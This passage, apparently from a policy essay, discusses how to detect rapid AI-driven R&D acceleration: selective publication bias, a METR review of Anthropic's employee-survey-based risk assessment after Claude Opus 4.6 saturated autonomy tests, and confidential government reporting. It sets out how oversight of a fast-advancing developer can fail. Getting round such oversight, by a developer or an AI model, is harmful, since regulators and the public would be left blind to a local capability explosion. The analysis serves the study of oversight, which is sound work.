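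Selective publication can make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Suppose five developers are progressing at 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.0 times their old pace, an average of about 1.5. If only the two fastest publish, outsiders see an average of 1.9. A developer approaching Hanson's condition would have the opposite incentive, to stay quiet, because its lead would depend on rivals and governments not reacting. Voluntary reports would therefore be least reliable in the case that matters most.

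A company's own safety rules can add to the pressure if passing a threshold obliges it to do something expensive. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the limit of most of the company's tests of autonomous work. Even if all 16 respondents to such a survey said no, as many as one in six of their colleagues might say yes. METR recommended a larger sample, more finely graded answers and indicators that give earlier warning. A company could also commit to its questions and thresholds before it sees the results, which would make it harder to choose a convenient reading.

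Confidential reporting would ease the conflict between secrecy and oversight. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive figures privately and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Those totals would help detect a general explosion, in which everyone speeds up together, but would be nearly useless for detecting a local one. If one developer's innovation tripled while its rivals' did not change, the total could look the same as if every company had made a modest gain, so somebody would have to see each developer's figures separately.
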